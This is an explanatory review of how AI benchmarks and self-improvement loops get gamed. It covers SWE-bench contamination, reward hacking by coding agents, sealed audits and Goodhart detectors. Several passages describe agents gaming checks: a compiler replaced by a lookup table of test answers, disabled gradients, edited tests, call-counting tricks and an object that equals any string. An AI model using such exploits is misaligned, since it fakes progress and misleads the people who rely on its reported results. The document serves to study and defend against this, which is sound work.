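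These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that its model found hard, which are more likely to be unfair. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. The *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, previously gave an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The other reason was contamination, meaning a model has seen the test material during training. The projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

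OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. Memory is also hard to separate from skill. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes that a later version had added an `edit_only` setting, which the tests required but the bug report didn't mention. An experienced human developer might know that too. This knowledge helped the model pass an unfair test, but would be no use for fixing a bug that nobody had fixed yet.

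### How much of the progress was real

Most of the early rise on SWE-bench Verified probably reflects better programming, because a model can rarely fix a bug in a large project by chance. OpenAI still considers the early scores a strong signal of progress. The later gains are harder to interpret. In the six months before OpenAI's announcement, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, or 30 problems. GPT-5.2 alone had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. Earlier models may have solved some of these too, so this doesn't prove that the last six points came from contamination, but it makes them uninformative.

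A model that solved every fair problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% and two other models were above 96%, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Vals AI, which has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that the auditors found flawed. The score alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the fixes or inferred from the surrounding code what the tests would expect, or whether some of the flaws were less serious than the auditors thought.

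Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, the same models did significantly better. The gain came from removing obstacles, so the old scores had understated what the models could do. Epoch AI also deletes the later history of each project so agents can't look up the human solution.

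Even a fair test covers only some of a project's requirements for a change. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three supply 95 of its 500 problems.

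### Mergeable code and consistent answers

The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a code change, meaning accept it into the project. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should use this standard because correct code is now the minimum. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 uses hidden tests to check whether the change works, and a rubric written by maintainers also covers its style and whether it follows the project's conventions.

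FrontierCode also has limits. Its rubrics predict what a maintainer would decide, and models trained against rubrics have learned to satisfy the items without improving the answer. Maintainers also disagree about style. The tasks come from real open-source projects, so future models may train on the solutions. Epoch AI's verdict on version 1.1 was "Not enough info".

Many benchmarks also reward guessing, and most report an average, which doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions every time or on different ones. To tell these cases apart, testers can ask each question several times and count it as solved only if every answer is right.

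A model's average score on a single try doesn't show how consistently it answers each question. Suppose a model scores 97%. If it has a 97% chance of being right on every question, and its errors are independent, it will answer about 86% of the questions correctly on all five of five tries (0.97^5). If it always fails the same 3% of questions, that figure will stay at 97% however many times the questions are repeated. This difference matters to someone who relies on the model for a routine task every day.

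Requiring consistency also prevents a model from passing by guessing right once. But the score depends on the number of tries. With ten tries instead of five, the model with independent errors would score 74%, so consistency scores from benchmarks that use different numbers of tries are not directly comparable.

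## Agents that optimise their own benchmark score

A coding agent can edit a program, run a test that returns a score, keep the edit if the score has risen, and start again from the new version. It can repeat this hundreds of times by itself. A company that tests many variants of a model on a leaderboard does the same kind of selection, but it has to build and submit each variant.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a popular form of this loop. The agent may edit one file of code but not the file that contains the evaluation. It follows plain-language instructions to log each attempt and keep only changes that improve the score. People who scaled up the loop named Goodhart's law as its central weakness. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement when the loop edits the agent's own code.

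### Gains that vanish outside the test

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI measured how often such loops raise the score without improving the result. They reported the experiment in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and reprinted it in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers took 43 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark for kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The agent had to speed up a kernel and saw how fast its version ran in isolation. The researchers then used the finished kernel to train complete models and measured whether training got faster. They also used ten scheduling, packing and graph problems from ALE-Bench, a benchmark based on programming contests. For these problems, the agent saw its score on a limited set of cases,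 while the researchers scored its program on the full hidden set.

The agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5, with 100 steps per run and three runs per task. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking, the field's usual term for metric gaming, if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. For kernels, this meant that the kernel ran faster in isolation but either did not speed up training or failed when used in it. By this definition, 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking.

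Some exploits are easy to recognise. An agent can switch off the gradients that training depends on, write a kernel that handles only the array sizes in the test, or lower the numerical precision of the whole program. In *Kevin* (2025), an earlier project that trained models to write kernels, small models copied the reference code. A stronger model rewrote the trivial operations in a task and left the slow one untouched.

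The definition also covers some honest work. Suppose an operation takes up 2% of training time and the agent makes it twice as fast. Training then takes 1% less time, a gain that measurement noise could easily hide, so the run may count as hacking even though the agent did what the task asked. On ALE-Bench, the failure is overfitting to the visible cases, which doesn't require a trick either. The two percentages are best read as the share of runs whose gains did not carry over, and probably fewer runs involved an exploit.

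The divergence on KernelBench grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. In the paper's abstract, these figures are the rate of reward hacking, but in its main text they are the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one. The two measures differ if some kernels speed up training without appearing faster when tested in isolation, which may be why 57.8% is lower than the overall rate of 73.8%. Some of the growth is also to be expected, because a run can't count as hacking until it has improved the visible score, and fewer runs will have done so after 10 steps. But if the main text is right, visible successes grew by 31 percentage points more than real ones.

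### Asking the agent to review its work

Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy called retrospection. At certain points, the model reads the history of the search, including code changes and scores, and judges whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If the answer is yes, a warning goes into the instructions for later steps. The table shows the share of runs that counted as reward hacking.

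| When the agent reviews its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Nothing about the method explains why reviewing 15% of steps should help on KernelBench when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Chance in individual runs can't easily explain a 17-point drop either, because each KernelBench figure comes from 387 runs if the team ran every combination. Each ALE-Bench figure comes from only about 90 runs, so differences of up to 15 points could be noise, but the rise to 64.8% is larger than that.

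One likely reason for the mixed results is that, although the agent received advice, the search still favoured whatever scored highest on the visible test. The kind of failure may also matter, because a reviewer can spot a disabled gradient in the code, whereas a program that overfits a few test cases looks much like a good one.

### How selection favours an exploit

In the main experiments of *SpecBench*, agents built 30 complete systems, from a program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined those features the way a real user would.

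One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and printed the stored answer. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, 7,900 lines long, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the lookup table over the real compiler because the table had the higher visible score.

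Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features separately and they failed when used together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two pass rates a "reward hacking gap", but tests that combine features are also harder, and even the real compiler had a gap of 10 points.

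They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. It had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. The test suite that guided its development checked only whether valid programs ran correctly, so nothing had pushed the model to make the compiler reject invalid ones.

Longer searches did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became more severe. Adding visible tests that combine features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

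### Held-out tests inside the loop

A self-improvement loop can instead select changes using a score that the agent doing the work never sees. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* with a system called AIDE². One agent rewrites the code of a second agent, which then works on a set of AI research tasks. The second agent sees public scores as it works and submits one solution per task. The system grades these solutions on private data and keeps the rewrite only if their average grade is higher than the current version's.

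In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Picking the best of 100 versions favours lucky ones, so the researchers also tested the final version on four outside benchmarks that played no part in the selection. It matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four.

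Reward hacking on kernel tasks, which the loop had not used either, fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. These percentages come from 38 combinations of kernel and model, so the number of cases fell from 21 to 12, three fewer than the engineers' agent. The result shows that selecting on a score need not increase gaming, but it is too small to establish that private grades reduce it.

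The final version also patched a private scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, which seems fair, but it means the agent's code could affect its own private grade.

A held-out test loses value when an agent repeatedly uses it to decide which changes to keep. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), small models repeatedly edited their own instructions and kept any edit that raised their score on the same 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, they still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of these edits brought no improvement on fresh questions, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

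ZayxShawn proposes a stricter rule that works like a series of bets. Both versions answer the same questions, and only questions that exactly one of them gets right count. The stake starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new version is right, and is halved when only the old one is. The loop accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row from the start are enough, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6.

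In tests that hid one large improvement among useless edits, the rule accepted only that improvement. When the improvement was smaller, the rule was slightly too cautious and captured 14 of the 18 points available. The guarantee applies to each edit separately, so an agent that tries 100 useless edits could still accept about five.

Some of the gain in a long optimisation loop can be real even when the score overstates it. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) followed agents that edited code for language tasks. By the 300th round, gains measured inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on held-out tests, so an apparent improvement of 10 points was only about 4 or 5 points on those tests. The agents had also begun to repeat a few kinds of edit that reliably raised the score.

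A stricter design keeps the held-out results out of the search altogether. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), the system runs the held-out evaluation only after freezing a candidate, and rejects the candidate without further optimisation if it fails. The drawback is that the agent learns nothing from a near miss.

Held-out tests can also become too easy. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an agent's update raised its score from 0.927 to 0.944 on visible tasks, but both versions scored 1.000 on held-out tasks. The system rejected the update because it doubled the running cost. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators improve along with the agents, but adopts a new evaluator only after checking it against an external reference.

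Hidden tests also give a less inflated estimate of what current agents can do. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) gave 13 leading models 45 AI research tasks, each with a working baseline. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score. The best possible score is sometimes 100% accuracy or zero error, which may be unattainable, so the figure may understate how much of the achievable improvement the model found.

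### When the agent also writes the tests

EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Many current agents also evaluate their own results, by writing tests for their code.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both the program and its tests. The researchers then tested the final programs on hidden games.

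The 35 results covered seven models and five games. Every model gave its final program a score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the programs played worse than random button presses. Six of these were Pong programs that lost every point, which is only slightly worse than random play (−21 against −20.7). The failure was much clearer in other cases, such as Qwen3.6-Plus's programs for Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, which all scored 0 although the model gave each at least 0.92.

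The comparison is a little unfair to the models because self-scores usually measured how many of its own tests a program passed, rather than points in a game. The hidden games also ran under changed conditions that the models couldn't observe, such as commands that sometimes repeated, so a model might have tested its program sensibly and still been wrong about the hidden games. But the self-scores would have given a developer no warning that a program was useless.

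Sometimes a model never found a program that played well, even though its tests passed. Guo and colleagues call this failure to discover. In other cases, the model found a good program and later overwrote it with a worse one, which they call failure to retain. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its programs passed nearly all of its own tests throughout. Better checks on updates can prevent failure to retain, but not failure to discover.

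Newer models can learn from experience and still lose what they have learned. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) let models write notes, strategies and tools between board games, and measured their progress in held-out games. At chess against a strong program, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% of the available points to an average of 73.3% in the last five rounds. Several other models stayed about level, and a few declined. Claude Opus 5 made large gains at Go, but in the final round it wrote a faulty tool and its score dropped sharply. The experiment required updates to run without errors, but not to play better than the previous version.

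### A sealed audit, step by step

Guo and colleagues propose a check called the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent keeps writing its own tests, but they no longer decide which program survives. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests, and the system checks that they are valid.
2. The agent's tests produce a self-score, which the agent can use for debugging.
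3. The system runs the current program and the new one on hidden trials. These are separate from the agent's tests and from the final evaluation.
4. The system accepts the new program unless it scores clearly lower than the current one.
5. The agent learns only whether the system accepted or rejected its program, which is one bit of information.
6. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests.

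The permitted drop in step 4 is a fixed percentage of the current score or a fixed amount, whichever is larger. With a 10% allowance and a current score of 20, the system would accept any score of 18 or more. The allowance prevents noise from blocking harmless updates, but small losses can add up because each accepted version becomes the new standard. Ten successive drops of 10% would take the score from 20 to about 7.

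The argument for an outside check rests on a limit to what any rule can achieve with the evidence the agent already has. Suppose that evidence follows one probability distribution when an update is harmless and another when it is harmful. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any single event. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Then

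false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV.

A rule accepts a harmless update with probability 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a harmful one with probability equal to the false acceptance rate. Acceptance is an event, so these two probabilities can't differ by more than TV, and rearranging gives the bound.

If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so one must be at least 0.4. For example, an agent's tests might pass 95% of harmless updates and 75% of harmful ones. If the pass or fail result is the only evidence, accepting every update that passes means rejecting 5% of the harmless ones and accepting 75% of the harmful ones, which adds up to exactly 0.8.

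The bound allows for good self-written tests, which can have a TV close to 1. But an agent can't get past the bound by studying the same evidence more carefully. A sealed audit helps only if its trials add evidence that distinguishes good updates from bad ones.

### Results in Breakout

The table gives the average final Breakout score over three runs. The number after each ± is half the difference between the best and worst scores. A human player scores about 30.5 and random play scores 1.7.

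| Model | No check | Own tests with rollback | SEAL | SEAL, audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
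| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models did better with SEAL than with no check, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times if SEAL had no effect. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Doubao's best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart, so its average is a poor predictor of what a fourth run would score.

Guo and colleagues also tried two restrictions on the agents' own tests. One allowed the agent only to make its tests stricter, which doesn't stop it from testing the wrong thing. The other required the agent's program to beat a trivial baseline. With either restriction, four of the six models scored lower than with no check at all.

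The methods in the table didn't all receive the same number of proposed updates, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison with equal numbers. Across four models, the average final score was 7.7 with no check, 13.9 with the agent's own tests and rollback, and 15.4 with SEAL. About 80% of SEAL's improvement over no check was therefore achievable without outside evidence. Most of the benefit seems to have come from being able to return to an earlier program. But the agents' own tests were unreliable for deciding when to do so, since in the main experiment they lowered the average score of three of the five models that finished.

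Five of the six models did worse when they were shown the audit's scores after each rejection, and none did better. Doubao dropped the most, from 35.1 to 12.7. A decline is plausible because an agent that sees the scores can start to optimise them. But most of the differences were small compared with the spread between runs, so the experiment is only modest evidence for hiding the scores.

SEAL improved the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons across three other games. DeepSeek and MiniMax still lost every point at Pong, because there was no good program for the audit to preserve.

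### What a sealed audit can guarantee

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove how far an agent's apparent progress on an audit can exceed its real progress. They use a loss, an error score where lower is better, and reward the agent after each step by

reward = audit loss before the step − audit loss after it.

Suppose the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.5, up to 1.8 and down to 1.2. The rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8, the difference between the first loss and the last. The intermediate losses cancel out, so an agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly raising and lowering the loss.

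A real audit has a limited number of trials, so its measured loss contains some error. Let Δ be the largest error for any version of the agent that the process could reach. The starting loss might look Δ too high and the final loss Δ too low, so

measured improvement ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

If Δ is 0.1 and the measured improvement is 0.8, at least 0.6 of it is real. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, because only the first and last measurements matter. With N reachable versions, n independent trials and a loss between 0 and R, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

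Δ ≤ R × √(log(2N/δ) / (2n)).

N includes every version the agent might have written if the audit's answers had been different, which helps explain why one-bit answers are useful. If the agent's choices depend only on past answers, ten rounds of acceptances and rejections can lead to at most 1,024 versions, including the first. With δ at 5% and scores from 0 to 1, the allowance 2Δ is about 0.05 for 10,000 trials. For 100 trials it is 0.46, so a small audit guarantees very little. A score with 1,000 possible values reveals about as much information as ten one-bit answers.

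The guarantee fails if the reward counts gains but not setbacks. An agent could then repeatedly forget and relearn the same thing, earning the same reward each time. In a test of this, the agent accumulated 1.42 points of reward while its audit loss got slightly worse.

It also fails if the agent chooses the data that determine its reward, because the agent can pick data on which it improves easily. Mittal and Gupta measured about 29 points of progress on such data but about 0.7 points on the sealed audit.

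A third way to break the guarantee is to let the agent query the same audit too often. In a simplified attack, a program made 8,000 queries to an audit of 200 examples and received exact scores. Its apparent progress exceeded its real progress by 3.24, nearly twice the calculated allowance of 1.64. The formula still holds, but the allowance no longer covered all the versions the program could reach. The excess stayed below the allowance when the audit used a fresh sample for each query, rounded the scores, reported a result only once, or was enlarged to 3,200 examples.

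A model with enough capacity can memorise audit examples if it is trained on them. After direct training on 24 audit examples, one model appeared to improve by 2.39 but had become 1.50 worse on fresh examples.

The check that compares the scores must be hard to influence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of attempts to improve an AI judge inside such a loop. Four rounds of changes to the judge's criteria produced no progress, and the only gain came from fixing the order of its output. The paper recommends using AI judges for advice and fixed, deterministic checks for the final decision.

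Even a deterministic check can't be right about every program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this by constructing an update that works well if the check rejects it and badly if the check accepts it. The proof assumes that the update can predict the check's decision, which is much harder in practice when the trials are hidden. The paper also proves guarantees for loops with a limited number of proposals and tests, but these cover only the proxy that the tests measure.

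The theorem on sealed audits has the same restriction, since it limits how misleading a score can be only for trials of the same kind as the audit's. If the audit differs from real use, an update can pass without gaming it and still do harm. In one of Guo and colleagues' Breakout runs, an update that SEAL accepted raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while the final evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

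## Detecting the gap between a metric and its goal

A sealed audit's results apply only to trials like those it included, so developers also need a way to detect a gap between the metric and its goal that appears once people use the system. The simplest method is to score the same outputs with an objective and a subjective measure and track whether the two scores rise and fall together.

### Two measures of the same outputs

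To extend the invented tax example, suppose a company releases the original adviser as version A and later replaces it with version B. Each version makes 1,000 recommendations, which users accept or reject. Experts later check every recommendation against the law.

| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 700 | 680 |
| Share of right ones that users accept | 80% | 90% |
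| Share of wrong ones that users accept | 40% | 65% |
| All accepted recommendations | 680 (68%) | 820 (82%) |
| Accepted and right | 560 | 612 |
| Accepted but wrong | 120 | 208 |

A company that looked only at acceptance would prefer release B, because acceptance rises from 68% to 82%. Accuracy falls by just 2 percentage points, which might not worry anyone. The problem shows in the false acceptance rate, which rises from 40% to 65%, and users act on 208 wrong recommendations instead of 120. Users also become worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They accepted right recommendations 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones with release A, but only 25 points more often with release B.

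Users also accept 52 more correct recommendations with Release B. These outweigh the 88 extra mistakes only if the harm from following wrong advice is less than about 59% of the benefit from following correct advice. That seems unlikely for tax advice, where a mistake can lead to a fine.

### Sample sizes and false alarms

Most companies can't afford to have experts check every recommendation, so they have to rely on a random sample. The sample should include rejected recommendations, because the false acceptance rate depends on how many wrong ones users turned down.

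The table shows the standard error of the measured change between the two releases, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. A change at least twice as large as its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

| Recommendations checked per release | Standard error, false acceptance rate | Standard error, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 points | 9 points |
| 200 | 9 points | 5 points |
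| 1,000 | 4 points | 2 points |

With 200 checks per release, the 25-point rise in false acceptance would usually stand out, but the 2-point fall in accuracy would not, even with 1,000 checks. It would take more than 4,000 for that fall to reach twice its standard error, so a company that tracked accuracy alone could miss the change for a long time.

Random noise can also look like a problem. A company that runs a check every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks, so it should confirm any alarm on a fresh sample before acting. A change in the questions can also cause a false alarm. If the harder tax cases arrive in January, accuracy will fall then whichever release is running, so a fair comparison gives both releases the same questions.

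There is no single right frequency for these checks. A sensible minimum is one comparison before each release and a continuing sample afterwards, with more checks where mistakes would do more harm. Checking several times during a training run allows early stopping.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a theoretical and experimental study of long-lived personal assistants, Su (2026) recommends randomly choosing which outputs to check. An agent that can predict the checks needs to behave well only when one is coming. Su also advises keeping some tasks whose results never influence the agent's rewards or permissions.

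When several parties contribute to a system, the checks also have to go where gaming is most likely. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) study organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. They measure how far a participant can raise the metric per unit of real harm, and combine public tests with private ones. They also give a simple method for dividing a limited audit budget and prove that it achieves at least 63% of what the best possible division would.

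### A legal model that stopped answering

Developers who record both measures throughout training can also summarise the gap in a single statistic. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tried two such statistics in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward, which favoured citations, legal jargon and length regardless of whether the answer was right.

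The reward climbed steadily during training, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2% because the model had almost stopped giving answers. The share of its replies that ended with the required "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Sahoo and Shenk call this the Saul Goodman effect, after a lawyer in a television series.

They describe it as strategic abstention and argue that never committing to an answer is the best policy under such a reward. But although the reward gives the model no reason to add an answer line to a long, jargon-filled reply, it doesn't penalise adding one.

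A more mundane explanation is that replies may have been cut off before they reached the answer, which the instructions put at the end. Replies could be at most 256 tokens long, but the reward kept rising with length well beyond that. By the second half of training, the average reply was 250 tokens long. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without testing the model with a higher limit. In either case, a detector needs to catch that the model earned more reward while becoming nearly useless.

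The trained model was right 65.7% of the time when it answered, compared with 55.6% before training. It gave only about 35 answers, so this is only weak evidence that it kept its legal ability. On a smaller set of questions, the same figure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one right answer out of five.

### Rolling correlation and the regret gap

One of the two statistics is the rolling correlation between the reward and a true score, over a window of 128. The true score is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Sahoo and Shenk expect a correlation near 1 when the reward tracks the goal and near 0 or below when it no longer does. The correlation they measured hovered around zero and ended at −0.02.

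However, a useful proxy can have a correlation with its goal well below 1. In the invented tax example, acceptance is a useful signal for release A, but its correlation with correctness is only 0.39. For release B, the correlation is 0.30. With a window of 128, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the correlation would probably miss a change that is obvious from the false acceptance rate.

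The correlation also doesn't account for averages. If every answer became equally more persuasive and none became more correct, the average rating would rise, but the correlation might not change, because it measures whether the higher-rated answers are the more correct ones at a given moment.

The regret gap does compare averages over time:

regret gap = rise in reward − α × rise in true score.

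Here α is the amount by which the reward normally rises when the true score rises by 1. Suppose α is 2, and since the start the reward has risen by 1.5 and the true score by 0.2. The real improvement accounts for 0.4 of the rise in reward, so the regret gap is the remaining 1.1. Sahoo and Shenk's run ended with a similar gap of 1.097.

The weak point is α, which they estimated from the first 10% of training, assuming that the reward and the true score still moved together. Their own results suggest that the two had already diverged, since accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% by step 45 of 476, within that period. If the two measures move in opposite directions while α is being estimated, α is negative, and later falls in the true score make the regret gap smaller instead of larger. A developer would do better to estimate α from earlier models whose quality is already known.

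The choice of true score matters just as much. Before training, the model got 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong, for an average score of 0.10. Afterwards it got about 7% right and 4% wrong, for an average of 0.03. The true score barely moved while accuracy fell sharply, because the model left most questions unanswered and so made few mistakes. Counting unanswered questions separately would have shown the failure.

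### Groups that an average hides

Both measures can look healthy on average even when the proxy is misleading for some users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the tax adviser's users are employees and 20% are self-employed. An update raises accuracy from 70% to 74% for employees but lowers it from 70% to 54% for the self-employed, so overall accuracy stays at 70%. If acceptance rises in both groups, the totals won't show that a fifth of users now get much worse advice.

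Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes an automatic check for such groups. It is meant for companies that run A/B tests and can't wait months for the outcome they care about, such as whether users stay, so they decide on the basis of an early signal such as clicks. PROXIMA gives the early signal a reliability score:

reliability = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F).

C is the correlation between the early and long-term effects across experiments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which both effects have the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups in which the early signal has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect.

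Amudala tested it by simulating 50 A/B tests on a public dataset of 14 million advertising records and 30 on another with about 7,000 users of a video app. The best early signals scored 0.80 for advertising and 0.62 for video. Their fragility rates were 13% and 68%, so the video signal disagreed with the overall outcome in most groups. Decisions based on these signals still matched decisions based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time on average.

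A company that released every change without looking at any data would have matched that 98.4% agreement, because the long-term outcome favoured release in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests. PROXIMA also chose the same signals as plain correlation, so the tests don't show that it improves decisions.

PROXIMA's definition of fragility also has a gap, because it compares a group's early signal with the long-term effect on everyone rather than on that group. In the tax example, acceptance rises among the self-employed and the company's overall results may well improve, so PROXIMA would not flag the group that the update harms. Comparing the early signal with the long-term effect within each group would reveal the harm if the groups were large enough. Of 200 checks, only about 40 would concern the self-employed, so the 16-point fall in their accuracy would be only about one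 and a half times its standard error.

### An automatic alarm for AI judges

Some developers have built checks of this kind into their software. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Qualixar OS*, describes a system that assembles teams of AI agents, has AI judges score their work, and redesigns the teams whose work the judges reject. This repeated selection for the judges' approval invites gaming, so the system includes a "Goodhart detection" module with four warning signs:

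- Different judge models score the same output very differently, which may mean that the output exploits a quirk of one judge.
- Over the last 50 evaluations, stated confidence differs from actual accuracy by more than 0.15.
- Judges' scores rise more than 1.5 times as fast as a separate reward estimate predicts.
- The redesigned teams all start to look alike, as if the system had found one formula that pleases the judges.

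At medium risk, the system logs a warning and switches to another judge. At high risk, it discards the round and repeats it with a new panel.

The warning signs are reasonable, but the entropy threshold is doubtful. The module measures disagreement by entropy and raises the alarm when entropy falls below 0.3. *Qualixar OS* gives a formula for judges' votes in which entropy is zero when all the judges agree and rises as they split. If five judges vote four to one, entropy is already 0.5, so the alarm would sound only when they were unanimous. The rule makes sense only if the module calculates entropy another way, for instance from each judge's share of the total score.

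A companion module suspends a judge whose scores have drifted from their earlier pattern. It measures drift on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (nothing in common), and its threshold is 0.877, so a judge's scores could change almost completely before triggering a suspension.

Bhardwaj reports that the software passes 2,821 tests, but these check whether the code runs as intended. No experiment measured how often the Goodhart module catches gaming or raises a false alarm, so the module is best seen as a design that still needs testing. The system also solved all 20 tasks in a set built for it, but Bhardwaj says the module needs at least 50 evaluations to give reliable signals. In a small test of the redesign loop, average scores fell from 0.564 to 0.519 over three rounds, a difference that could easily be chance.

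### Tests that no honest program can pass

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples that they know with certainty are gaming. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such examples in *ImpossibleBench* by taking coding problems from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and changing the tests to contradict the written description. Only a program that violates the description can pass the changed tests. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime.

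In the "one-off" version, a single test checks for a wrong result, while in the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. The researchers then kept only the SWE-bench tasks that neither the original human solution nor an unchanged program could pass, which left 349 in each version, alongside 103 contest problems. Agents could see and edit the tests but were instructed not to edit them.

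GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created a value that compared as equal to any text, so it could match two contradictory answers at once.

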